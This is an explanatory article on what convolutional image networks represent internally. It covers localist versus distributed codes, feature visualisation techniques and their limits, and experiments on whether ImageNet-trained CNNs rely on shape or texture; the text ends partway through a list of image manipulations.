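# What convolutional networks represent inside, and whether single units or patterns of units carry it

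## Units, directions, and the difference between localist and distributed codes

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an artificial neural network built for images. It takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, passes it through a series of layers, and outputs a score for each category on a fixed list, such as tiger shark, lighthouse or lamp. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but training determines what the layers detect. Training adjusts millions of connection weights until the scores agree with the labels on a large set of photographs. The intermediate layers, called hidden layers, end up detecting edges, textures, fur, wheels and faces, though no one programmed them to.

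A hidden layer might represent something like "dog face" with a localist code or a distributed code. In a localist code, one component of the layer stands for the dog face, and an observer could read that component alone. In a distributed code, a pattern over many components stands for it, and each component also takes part in the patterns for other things. The disagreement over these codes is older than modern CNNs and came to them from neuroscience and psychology. Much of it has always been about definitions.

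### From an image to a stack of channels

A colour photograph enters the network as an array of height × width × 3, with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The network slides each filter across the image. At every stop it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces any negative result with zero. This last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For filter k at position (x, y):

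A(x, y, k) = max(0, bₖ + Σ Wₖ(i, j, c) · I(sx + i, sy + j, c))

Here, I is the input, Wₖ and bₖ are the filter's weights and bias, and s is the stride (how many pixels the filter moves at each step). The sum runs over the filter's positions i, j and the input's channels c.

Suppose a filter with two weights, −1 and +1, and no bias is applied to two neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.7, so the filter detects an edge from dark to light. If the edge is reversed, the sum is −0.7, and the ReLU sets it to 0.

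Each filter produces one map of results, called a channel, and the maps together form a new array of height × width × channels. The next layer takes this array as its input, so its filters combine all the channels below. Here, a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer (a layer where every neuron has a weight for every number in the layer below). A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. For a channel, this is either the value at one position or a value pooled over all positions.

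A pooling step sits between some layers. In max pooling, the common version, the network keeps only the largest value of each channel in every small neighbourhood. This shrinks the map and makes the output depend less on the exact position of a feature, such as an edge or an eye.

An activation's receptive field is the patch of the original image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth. A filter k positions wide adds (k − 1) times the spacing, in pixels, between neighbouring positions in the layer below to the receptive field's width. In AlexNet, a network from 2012, the first filters cover 11 × 11 pixels at a stride of 4. Pooling over 3 × 3 positions widens the receptive field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels and doubles the spacing to 8. The second layer's 5 × 5 filters then widen it to 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels.

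| AlexNet layer | Size of the array | Image patch behind one activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 11 × 11 pixels |
| conv2 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 51 × 51 pixels |
| conv5 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 163 × 163 pixels |
| fc6 and fc7 | 4,096 each | whole image |
| fc8 (output) | 1,000 | whole image |

A unit in conv1 takes input from too small a part of the image to detect a dog face, however the network is trained, while a unit in conv5 takes input from a large enough part that it could.

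The last layer has one unit per category, and a softmax function turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that this layer is localist by design, because the target for each category is a list of zeros with a single 1. Everyone agrees that the output layer has a tiger shark unit, for example. The dispute is about the earlier layers, where training could produce any code that worked.

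Most of the research uses a handful of networks. AlexNet has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and its success at classifying photographs began the current era of the field. VGG-16 (2014) has 16 layers of weights and uses small 3 × 3 filters throughout. GoogLeNet (2014), usually called InceptionV1 in this literature, runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. ResNet-50 (2015) has 50 layers, with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output.

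Two datasets, ImageNet and Places, also recur. The version of ImageNet that these networks use has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals. Places has scenes such as kitchens, bedrooms and forests, in 205 categories in an early version and 365 in a later one.

### Directions

A unit in one layer does not look at the units below it one at a time. It takes a weighted sum of them. Any such set of weights over the units of a layer is a direction, and a direction can track something that no unit tracks alone. Here are invented activations of two units for four images:

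| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| striped shirt | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| zebra | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| plain shirt | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| white horse | 1 | 2 | −1 |

No threshold on unit 1 separates the striped images from the plain ones, because the plain shirt (3) falls between the zebra (2) and the striped shirt (5). No threshold on unit 2 separates them either. The direction with weights (1, −1) does, giving 2 for both striped images and −1 for both plain ones. A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight, so unit 1 is the direction (1, 0).

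### Counting what a code can hold

The standard definitions of local and distributed representations come from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986). A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many elements for each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities.

Suppose a layer has ten units, each either on or off. If each category has its own unit, the layer can represent 10 categories. If each category is a set of three active units, it can represent 120 (10 × 9 × 8 divided by 3 × 2 × 1). If any pattern can stand for a category, it can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) sorts codes by the fraction of units active at any one time. A local code has the lowest fraction, a dense distributed code has about half its units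 active, and a sparse code falls in between, with a small fraction active for any one item. The paper's example of a local code is a computer keyboard, which has one key per letter. The ASCII code inside the computer, which writes each letter as a string of ones and zeros, is dense.

Dense codes have more capacity, but they can make absent categories look present when an image contains more than one category. Suppose each category turns on three of the ten units, and an image contains two categories with no units in common. Six units are on, and they contain 20 different sets of three, so 18 absent categories look just as present as the two real ones. Földiák calls these ghost items. The problem never arises with one unit per category. By his reckoning, a sparse code can hold several items at once and a dense code only one. Dense codes are also hard to read. Földiák and Endres (2008) note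 in *Sparse coding* that a reader has to take the whole population into account.

The advantage of distributed codes is generalisation. Hinton and his co-authors use the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, changing the connections of the chimpanzee units also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern, so the network becomes more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions too. If the two animals have separate units, the change doesn't carry over without an additional mechanism. Overlap is harmful when the items are unrelated, and the effect is then called interference.

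The fraction of active units doesn't determine what each unit stands for. A code could assign each category a random set of three units, or it could use three units that each mark a property the category has, such as fur, four legs and pointed ears. Földiák observes that the two schemes may be equally sparse, but only the second shows how two items are alike and can handle items the system has never encountered. This is probably the more important distinction for CNNs. A layer with units for fur, legs and ears would represent dogs with a distributed code, but each unit could still be interpreted on its own.

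Whether a code is localist or distributed therefore depends on what it represents. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, illustrate this with an early model of reading that has a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The letter layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit serves many words. Anyone who reports a localist or distributed code in a CNN has to say whether it represents ImageNet categories, object parts or textures.

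Sparseness is also easy to confuse with selectivity, which is how much more a unit responds to one category or concept than to others. Sparseness concerns how many units a given image activates, while selectivity concerns how many images activate a given unit. The two tend to occur together, but need not. If every unit in a layer responded only to dogs, all of them would be highly selective, but a picture of a dog would activate the whole layer.

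### The grandmother cell

In the late 1960s, two neuroscientists described the idea that one brain cell might stand for one familiar person. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed such cells in earnest and called them "gnostic units". Jerome Lettvin presented the idea as a joke in a 1969 lecture at MIT, telling his students about a fictional surgeon who removes the cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother and then moves on to study grandmother cells. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces how Lettvin's phrase "grandmother cell" became a working term without acquiring a fixed meaning. For instance, it was never clear whether such a cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers generally.

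By the 1980s most researchers had settled on distributed codes, and connectionists had developed a theory of these codes. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reopened the debate by arguing that recordings of highly selective neurons fit localist models well, and that psychologists had rejected grandmother cells too quickly.

In their reply, Plaut and McClelland raised three objections that carry over to CNNs. One is that showing a cell responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. They cite a study of 850 neurons in the monkey temporal lobe, in which one neuron responded strongly to a single face out of 27 and weakly to another. Nobody knows how it would have responded to faces outside that set. In practice, researchers can only estimate how sparse the responses are. One estimate was that each cell in the human medial temporal lobe responds to between 50 and 150 objects.

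They also accuse Bowers of confusing activity with knowledge. Activity is how units respond to an input, while knowledge is stored in the connections. In the reading model, the word "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", so the code looks distributed if judged by activity alone. But deleting the unit for "time" stops the model from recognizing "time" as a word, so the knowledge is local.

The last objection, which they consider the hardest to meet, is that it is unclear what "one thing" a unit stands for. People recognise a tulip or a piece of toast that they have never seen before, so recognition must draw on other tulips and other toast. A single unit for all tulips would lose distinctions that sometimes matter. If each tulip had its own unit, many units would contribute to recognising a new one, and the scheme would no longer be localist.

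Bowers answered in 2010, and quotes his answer in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. He says the theory was only ever about familiar categories. There may be one unit for tulips in general, which responds more weakly to similar flowers, and a person identifies a tulip when that unit passes a threshold. The look of a particular tulip might come from other cells active across the visual hierarchy. This answers the objection that the brain has too few neurons, but that was never Plaut and McClelland's main objection. He partly concedes their harder objection, because a pattern over many cells now represents everything about the flower beyond its being a tulip.

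Part of this argument is much easier to settle in CNNs, because the familiar categories are the training labels. Gale and colleagues, a group that includes Bowers, stress that researchers can record every unit's response to every training image, which no physiologist can do with a brain. They therefore use a strict definition of a localist unit, in which every image of one category must activate the unit more than any image of any other category. Bowers and his co-authors had earlier found units that met this standard in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, but only when the network had to hold several words in memory at once. They interpreted these units as a way to avoid ghost items. By that reasoning, localist units would be of little use in an image classifier, which has to name only one thing per photograph.

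### Selectivity, dependence and special axes

Claims about "what a unit represents" often mix up three separate questions.

To test whether a unit responds selectively, one shows the network images and records the unit's activations. This requires no information about the rest of the network, but the result depends on the selectivity measure.

A unit's selectivity does not establish whether the network depends on it. A unit might fire for every lighthouse and nothing else, yet silencing it (ablation) would change nothing if the next layer gave it a weight of zero. A unit that responds to forty unrelated categories might be indispensable. This is another form of Plaut and McClelland's distinction between activity and knowledge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes using selectivity to infer whether a network depends on a unit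 as a recurring mistake in both neuroscience and CNN research. It also gives a cautionary example from the prefrontal cortex, where researchers could still read out task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons.

In the stripes example, we could replace units 1 and 2 with two new axes, their difference and their sum, and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. Every later activation and the final scores would stay exactly the same, but the first new axis would separate striped from plain, which neither unit could do. The same kind of change can mix a layer of selective units into axes that aren't selective, again without affecting the scores. If training doesn't favor any particular set of axes, units should be selective no more often than randomly chosen directions, and studying units would be a matter of convenience. The ReLU acts on each unit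 separately, which is some reason to expect training to favor the unit axes, but only experiments can show how strongly it does.

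## Images that most excite a unit

To find out what a unit represents, researchers usually start with the images that activate it most. They can run a large set of photographs through the network and rank them by the unit's activation, or they can synthesise an image by starting from random noise and gradually changing the pixels to increase the activation. The second technique is called activation maximisation or feature visualisation.

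Much of what people believe about the insides of CNNs comes from the images that most excite their units. One example is the idea that early layers detect edges and late layers detect objects.

### Ranking photographs

Ranked photographs are real and varied, and a researcher can look at those that activate a unit weakly as well as those that activate it most. But objects often appear together in photographs. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs on grass, it may be responding to the dogs or to the grass. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives this as a reason for synthesising images instead. Gradient ascent should add grass only if grass raises the activation.

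Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a way to pick out the part of a photograph that excites a unit. Their "deconvnet" sets every activation in a layer to zero except one, then passes the result back through the earlier layers to the pixels. Max pooling discards the position of the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the deconvnet records those positions on the way up and puts the values back in the same places on the way down.

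Zeiler and Fergus used the method to redesign AlexNet. According to *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), their pictures showed that only a few neurons were active, so they shrank the filters and the stride in the first two layers.

### Gradient ascent on the image

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation for deep belief networks, an earlier kind of layered network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to CNNs and generated one representative image per category. They also showed that the deconvnet is closely related to gradient methods, which generalise it.

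Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and changes the image x, looking for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty that is large for unnatural images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search repeats one step many times:

x ← x + η · ∂[a(x) − λR(x)] / ∂x

The derivative gives the effect of each pixel on the objective, and η is the step size.

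The edge filter with weights −1 and +1 has an activation of 0.7 on pixels of brightness 0.2 and 0.9. Without the penalty, the derivatives are −1 and +1, so a step of 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.1 and 1.0 and raises the activation to 0.9. The next step makes the first pixel black, while the second stays at 1.0, the maximum brightness. The search ends there, with an activation of 1.0 and a picture of the filter, dark on the left and bright on the right.

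For deeper units, the derivatives change as the image changes, and the search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Erhan and colleagues usually got the same image from different random starts, but this doesn't seem to hold for CNNs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes CNN results from 2015 as heavily dependent on the starting image.

The target can be a channel at one position, a whole channel, or a category's output unit. For output units, researchers usually maximise the score before the softmax rather than the probability after it. The easiest way to raise the probability of "tiger shark" is often to lower the scores of the other 999 categories, and the resulting image may not look like a shark.

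### Why the result is noise, and how to prevent it

Without a penalty, gradient ascent produces an image that looks like static, and the unit responds to it very strongly. One reason is that tiny changes to many pixels add up. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If changing each by 0.01 raises the activation by 0.0001 on average, the total gain is about 15, though nobody would notice the change. Filters that move several pixels at a time also contribute, because they cover some pixels more often than others, which leaves a fine grid in the gradient. Olah and colleagues suspect that strided filters and pooling cause much of the noise, but say that they don't fully understand it. The same sensitivity to many small changes makes adversarial examples possible, which are images with tiny alterations that change the network's answer.

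One remedy is to penalise fine detail, or high frequencies. Total variation, a common penalty, adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has only 1, so the penalty is large for noise and small for a single sharp edge. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) blurred the image slightly during the search, alongside other regularisers. Blurring removes noise but also smears real edges, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) point out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*.

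Another remedy is to alter the image slightly and at random during the search, and to maximise the average activation over all the versions. Static that depends on exact pixel positions no longer excites the unit after a small shift, but a recognisable feature such as an ear still does. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, and shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

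They also search in different coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The Fourier parameterisation adjusts the waves' coefficients z in place of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

The factor w boosts the low frequencies, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The search can still reach any image, and the same image still excites the unit most, but each step adds more broad structure and less fine grain. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which image it ends on.

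A much stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second network, called a generator, can produce. The generator has learned to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and the search adjusts those numbers. The results look almost like photographs, but it's hard to know which of the two networks they reflect. Bladon and Bent (2026) warn in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* that a face in the output may come from what the generator has learned about faces and not from the system under study.

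By 2023 the remedies that avoid a generator were struggling with newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, compared images optimised for a vision transformer (a newer design that relates image patches to one another) with natural photographs. Even with the Fourier parameterisation, the optimised images had far more high-frequency content. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet and changes only the phases:

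x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

High-frequency waves can then never be stronger than in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues varied phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

Fel and colleagues tested the images on other classifiers. VGG16 classified 90% of the MACO images made from a ResNet as the intended category, against 20% for the older Fourier method. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, however, the two methods scored nearly the same for that network (313 and 318). Removing MACO's random crops, added noise and masking step raised the category score in one vision transformer from about 5 to about 12 but moved the images further from real examples of the category, so the more natural images were the weaker stimuli. They also acknowledge that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network has learned to rely on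 something unnatural, the image may have to look unnatural to reveal it.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still attributes the limited use of feature visualisation to its reliance on tricks and its trouble with deeper networks. But the older method may fail less completely than Fel and colleagues suggest. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), Zhu and Cangelosi combined Fourier coordinates with random transformations for 1,000 steps. They report coherent images from one of the networks on which Fel and colleagues say the approach fails, though they judged these images by eye.

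### From edges to objects

First-layer filters can be viewed directly as small colour images, so we don't need to synthesise images to see what excites them. In AlexNet, these filters show edges at various angles and blobs of colour.

Zhu and Cangelosi followed the progression through MobileNet, a small CNN:

| Depth in MobileNet | What the synthesised images show |
| --- | --- |
| layers 1 to 3 | edges, stripes at particular angles, fine textures |
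| layers 5 to 8 | honeycombs, grids, checkerboards, spirals |
| layers 9 to 12 | fur, eyes, flower-like and face-like shapes, parts of animals and plants |
| output | red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly" |

Eight years earlier, Olah and colleagues had described a similar sequence in InceptionV1, from textures to object parts to more complex concepts. ResNet50V2 also follows this sequence, with more coherent shapes in its deeper layers.

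The images that most excite units in the first and last layers are less informative than they look, because small receptive fields limit the first layers and the labels determine what the output units detect. The middle layers are less constrained, so their units could have responded most to images with no recognizable content. Many instead respond most to images that resemble textures and parts people have words for.

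*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes a major limitation of visualisation, which is that the interpretation is subjective and usually comes from the method's inventors. Experiments with human participants can test whether other people understand the images.

### Units with several preferred images

ImageNet's grocery store category includes rows of fruit and shopfronts seen from the car park. The network's output unit for this category has to respond to both, and ordinary gradient ascent tends to blend them into one incoherent picture. Nguyen and colleagues call such a unit multifaceted and separated its facets by choosing the image from which gradient ascent starts.

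For an output unit in a close variant of AlexNet, "Multifaceted Feature Visualization" took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the unit's category and recorded the 4,096 activations each produced in fc7. It reduced these activations to two dimensions, keeping similar photographs close together, and sorted the photographs into ten clusters. It then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started a separate search from each average for an image that excites the unit. For the grocery store unit, the resulting images showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront. The network scored some of these images higher as a custard apple or a fig than as a grocery store.

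One study clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that most activated each hidden unit, to find the unit's different facets. In conv1 and conv2, the facets looked alike. From conv3 upwards they differed, at first in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the kind of object.

The image generated to excite one unit in fc6 looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the photographs that most excited the unit also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest calling it a "something underwater" unit. They propose that either the clustering failed to separate several facets or the unit takes part in a distributed code for many categories. They tried the deconvnet and one other method on such units, but neither showed which explanation was right. The unit could also be both localist, for "underwater", and distributed, for "turtle".

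The method can also miss facets. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and very different starting images sometimes led to the same result. For example, searches that began from images of a white photocopier and a truck both produced an image of a yellow dog.

Olah and colleagues took a simpler approach, synthesising several images at once and adding a term to the objective that grows as the images become less alike. One unit in InceptionV1 had seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. The more varied images included some with no eyes and one whose edges curved the other way, so fur was a better description. The ranked photographs supported this description and even included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. The extra term can also introduce irrelevant differences, such as stray eyes, so the method includes checking the synthesised images against photographs.

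Some units were still hard to interpret after this treatment. One responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Researchers now call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to study, and they began to visualise directions, which are combinations of units. For example, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic. But a layer has infinitely many directions, and in 2017 they had "almost no clue" how to select the meaningful ones.

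### Activation atlases

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) visualised the patterns of activation that real images produce. The researchers ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and, for each, recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position. This gave a million patterns of up to several hundred numbers each. They laid the patterns out on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the patterns in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average.

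The objective needed a change, because the aim was to match a pattern v across the whole layer. The usual choice is the dot product of v with the activations h that the synthetic image produces. The researchers multiplied it by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two:

(h · v) × cosⁿ(h, v)

Suppose v is (1, 1). The activations (10, 0) and (5, 5) both have a dot product of 10 with v, though the first activates only one of the two units. Multiplying each dot product by the square of the cosine similarity with v (n = 2) lowers the first score to 5 and leaves the second at 10. The cosine term favours images that activate the units in the same proportions as v.

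The maps show the same progression from simple to complex. The early layer mixed3b contains mostly textures and simple patterns. The middle layer mixed4c has eyes, leaves and water, which many categories share. In mixed5b, just before the output, the images match the categories more closely. For example, sand and water both support the category "sandbar". They are in different places on the mixed4c map but have merged into a single pattern by mixed5b.

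In the atlas of mixed4d, support for "fireboat" comes from separate regions containing windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" more than they do "fireboat". So at this depth the network represents a fireboat with components that other categories also use, which is a distributed code for categories. The atlas doesn't show whether the pattern for windows consists mainly of one unit or of a hundred, because each cell is an average over the whole layer.

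The support scores are approximations, and the maps can show only patterns that occur in the sampled ImageNet photographs.

### What a maximum can establish

The image that most excites a unit may be very unlike the network's usual inputs. Bladon and Bent used a model that predicts human brain responses from the activity of a vision transformer to synthesise an image for the brain area that responds to faces. The model predicted a response of 0.34 to the synthetic image and 0.08 to a photograph of a face. Their system isn't a CNN, but the same problem applies to CNN units. The synthetic image doesn't show whether faces are the only ordinary images that produce a response of about 0.08, or whether clocks and dinner plates do too.

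In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes synthetic images in the same way as photographs. They used the output units of InceptionV1 because it is known what each should respond to, such as cats for the cat unit. They synthesised an image for each category with the 2017 method, fed it back into the network, and recorded the activations in every layer. Then they correlated these activations with those from photographs of the same category. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories.

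The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Some mismatch in the earliest layers is harmless, since a synthetic image may have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. But the mismatch extends into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as detecting object parts. The synthetic cat seems to activate the cat unit largely through a different path in the network than photographs of cats do, so it is poor evidence of how the network recognises cats in photographs. The experiment covered only output units. An image made for a unit in an early layer passes through fewer layers and might show less mismatch.

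Geirhos and colleagues showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to how the unit responds to ordinary photographs. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

Geirhos and colleagues prove limits on what a researcher can conclude from a perfect visualisation of a unit. Suppose the researcher knows the images that activate the unit most and least, and both activations, and wants to predict its activation for a new image. Guessing the midpoint of the range is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, and that the researcher can't even be sure whether the new activation is closer to the top or the bottom.

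Two units can have identical visualisations but respond differently to other images. For example, one unit might compute 9x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ + 9x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both units give their lowest value, 0, when both pixels are black and their highest, 10, when both are white, so their visualisations are the same. When only the first pixel is white, the first unit gives 9 and the second gives 1.

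Full guarantees about a unit's response to a new image are possible only in trivial cases, such as when the activation never changes or is a straight-line function of a single number. If a researcher knows that the activation changes slowly enough from image to image, they can at least tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the unit's minimum or maximum.

These are worst-case results about any possible input, and they don't show that predictions usually fail for photographs. In practice, researchers also look at ranked photographs. A better optimiser would not solve the problem, because the proofs already assume that the search has found the true maximum.

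### A distribution in place of one image

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to give up on the single best image. They ask how the mix of natural images would have to change for a unit's average activation to reach a chosen level, with the smallest possible departure from the original mix. The answer is

q(x) = p(x) · e^(β·s(x)) / Z

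where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is its activation, β sets the strength of the change, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In a hypothetical world, 90% of images are plain walls (activation 0), 9% are striped shirts (activation 2) and 1% are zebras (activation 5). With β = 0.5, the shares become 71%, 19% and 10%. With β = 1, zebras make up nearly half, but shirts rise to 22%, so one can still see that the unit responds to stripes in general. Gradient ascent would produce a zebra, or something more extreme than any zebra.

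Zhou and colleagues criticize both older methods. Photographs selected by an activation cut-off tend to have activations just above it, so a slightly different cut-off can change which examples a researcher sees and what the unit appears to represent. Gradient ascent finds a single peak, and because images have so many dimensions, that peak can be very unlike a typical sample.

They draw samples from q with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, and they nudge each step towards higher activation. They tried this on 100 learned features from one layer of a network they call DINOv3 ResNeXt Large. The features were extracted by a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions, so they are not single units. Human raters scored the clarity of the resulting images at 2.92 on a scale from 1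 to 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO.

The raters didn't score ranked photographs, so the study doesn't show that the samples are clearer than real images. In the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues also tuned every method to produce roughly the same activation as the four top photographs, which is still at the upper end of the range. Like earlier generators, the diffusion model may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network, as Zhou and colleagues concede.

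## Experiments that remove shape or texture from the image

The images that most strongly activate units seemed to show a CNN assembling edges into parts and parts into objects, and many researchers concluded that CNNs recognise objects by shape. Ordinary photographs can't test this, because an elephant's outline nearly always appears with an elephant's skin texture, and a network that labels the photograph "elephant" may have used either. Researchers have therefore altered images to separate shape from texture, and then looked only at the label the network produces.

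### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images with the shape of one category and the texture of another. Their best-known example is a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

The study used 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The texture for an animal was usually its fur or skin, and for bottles it was a picture full of bottles. All four networks in the study classified all of these photographs correctly.

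An algorithm called style transfer then combined an object with a texture. It adjusts an image until a CNN's activations match those for the object photograph and the correlations between its channels match those for the texture photograph. These correlations record which features occur together but not where they occur. This produced 1,280 images. In 1,200 of them, the object and texture came from different categories, so shape and texture conflicted.

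Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 categories onto the same 16. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network assigns 150 of 1,000 images to the category of their shape, 450 to the category of their texture and 400 to some other category. Its shape bias is 150/600, or 25%, because the measure excludes the last 400.

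| | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

In a control experiment, people still favoured shape when the instructions told them to go by texture.

Geirhos and colleagues also tried plain silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people on both. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers designed the conflict images to avoid this problem by looking more like photographs. The networks' texture bias was weaker, though, when the researchers made the conflict images by cutting object outlines out of texture photographs instead of using style transfer.

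The texture bias isn't built into the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues rendered each ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs.

### Classifying from small patches

ImageNet training might favour texture because small details are enough to get the labels right. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with networks that can use only small details. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s with many of the 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, which limits the receptive field of the last convolutional layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The network scores each small patch for every category,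 averages the scores over all the patches, and applies a softmax. Because the average doesn't depend on where the patches are, a BagNet has no information about their arrangement.

Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on both versions of ImageNet. The figures give the share of images for which the right category was among the network's top five answers:

| Largest patch the network can use | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
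| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| no such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Brendel and Bethge's own ImageNet figures are slightly higher, at 80.5% for 17-pixel patches, which they describe as AlexNet's level, and 87.6% for 33-pixel patches. Both are high for a network that can't tell whether an animal's head is attached to its body.

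BagNets often rely on patches that a person would not choose. The best evidence for "tench", a large fish, is often fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text is the main evidence for "book jacket", so a BagNet may mistake a T-shirt with writing on it for a book.

A BagNet can classify ImageNet this way, but ordinary CNNs might not, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of it in VGG-16. They scrambled photographs with a texture algorithm that preserves the correlations between a CNN's feature channels but not the layout of the image. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise. The test is lenient because the algorithm preserves the statistics that a CNN computes.

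In a second test, which didn't depend on that algorithm, Brendel and Bethge covered several separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up local evidence, the effect of covering the patches together should equal the sum of their separate effects. For VGG-16, the combined effect closely matched the sum once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The match was weaker for deeper, more accurate networks, which suggests that those networks combine distant parts of an image to some extent.

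### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion drawn from the conflict images. They object that the "texture" often contains colour and recognisable pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs, and that it fills the background as well as the object, which gives it more area than the shape. They also object that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

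Their alternative is to weaken one cue and see how much accuracy survives. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories and altered each in four ways:

- cutting it into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, to disrupt global shape (the object's overall outline)
- doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid, to disrupt local shape (the form of its parts)
- smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges, to weaken texture
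- removing the colour

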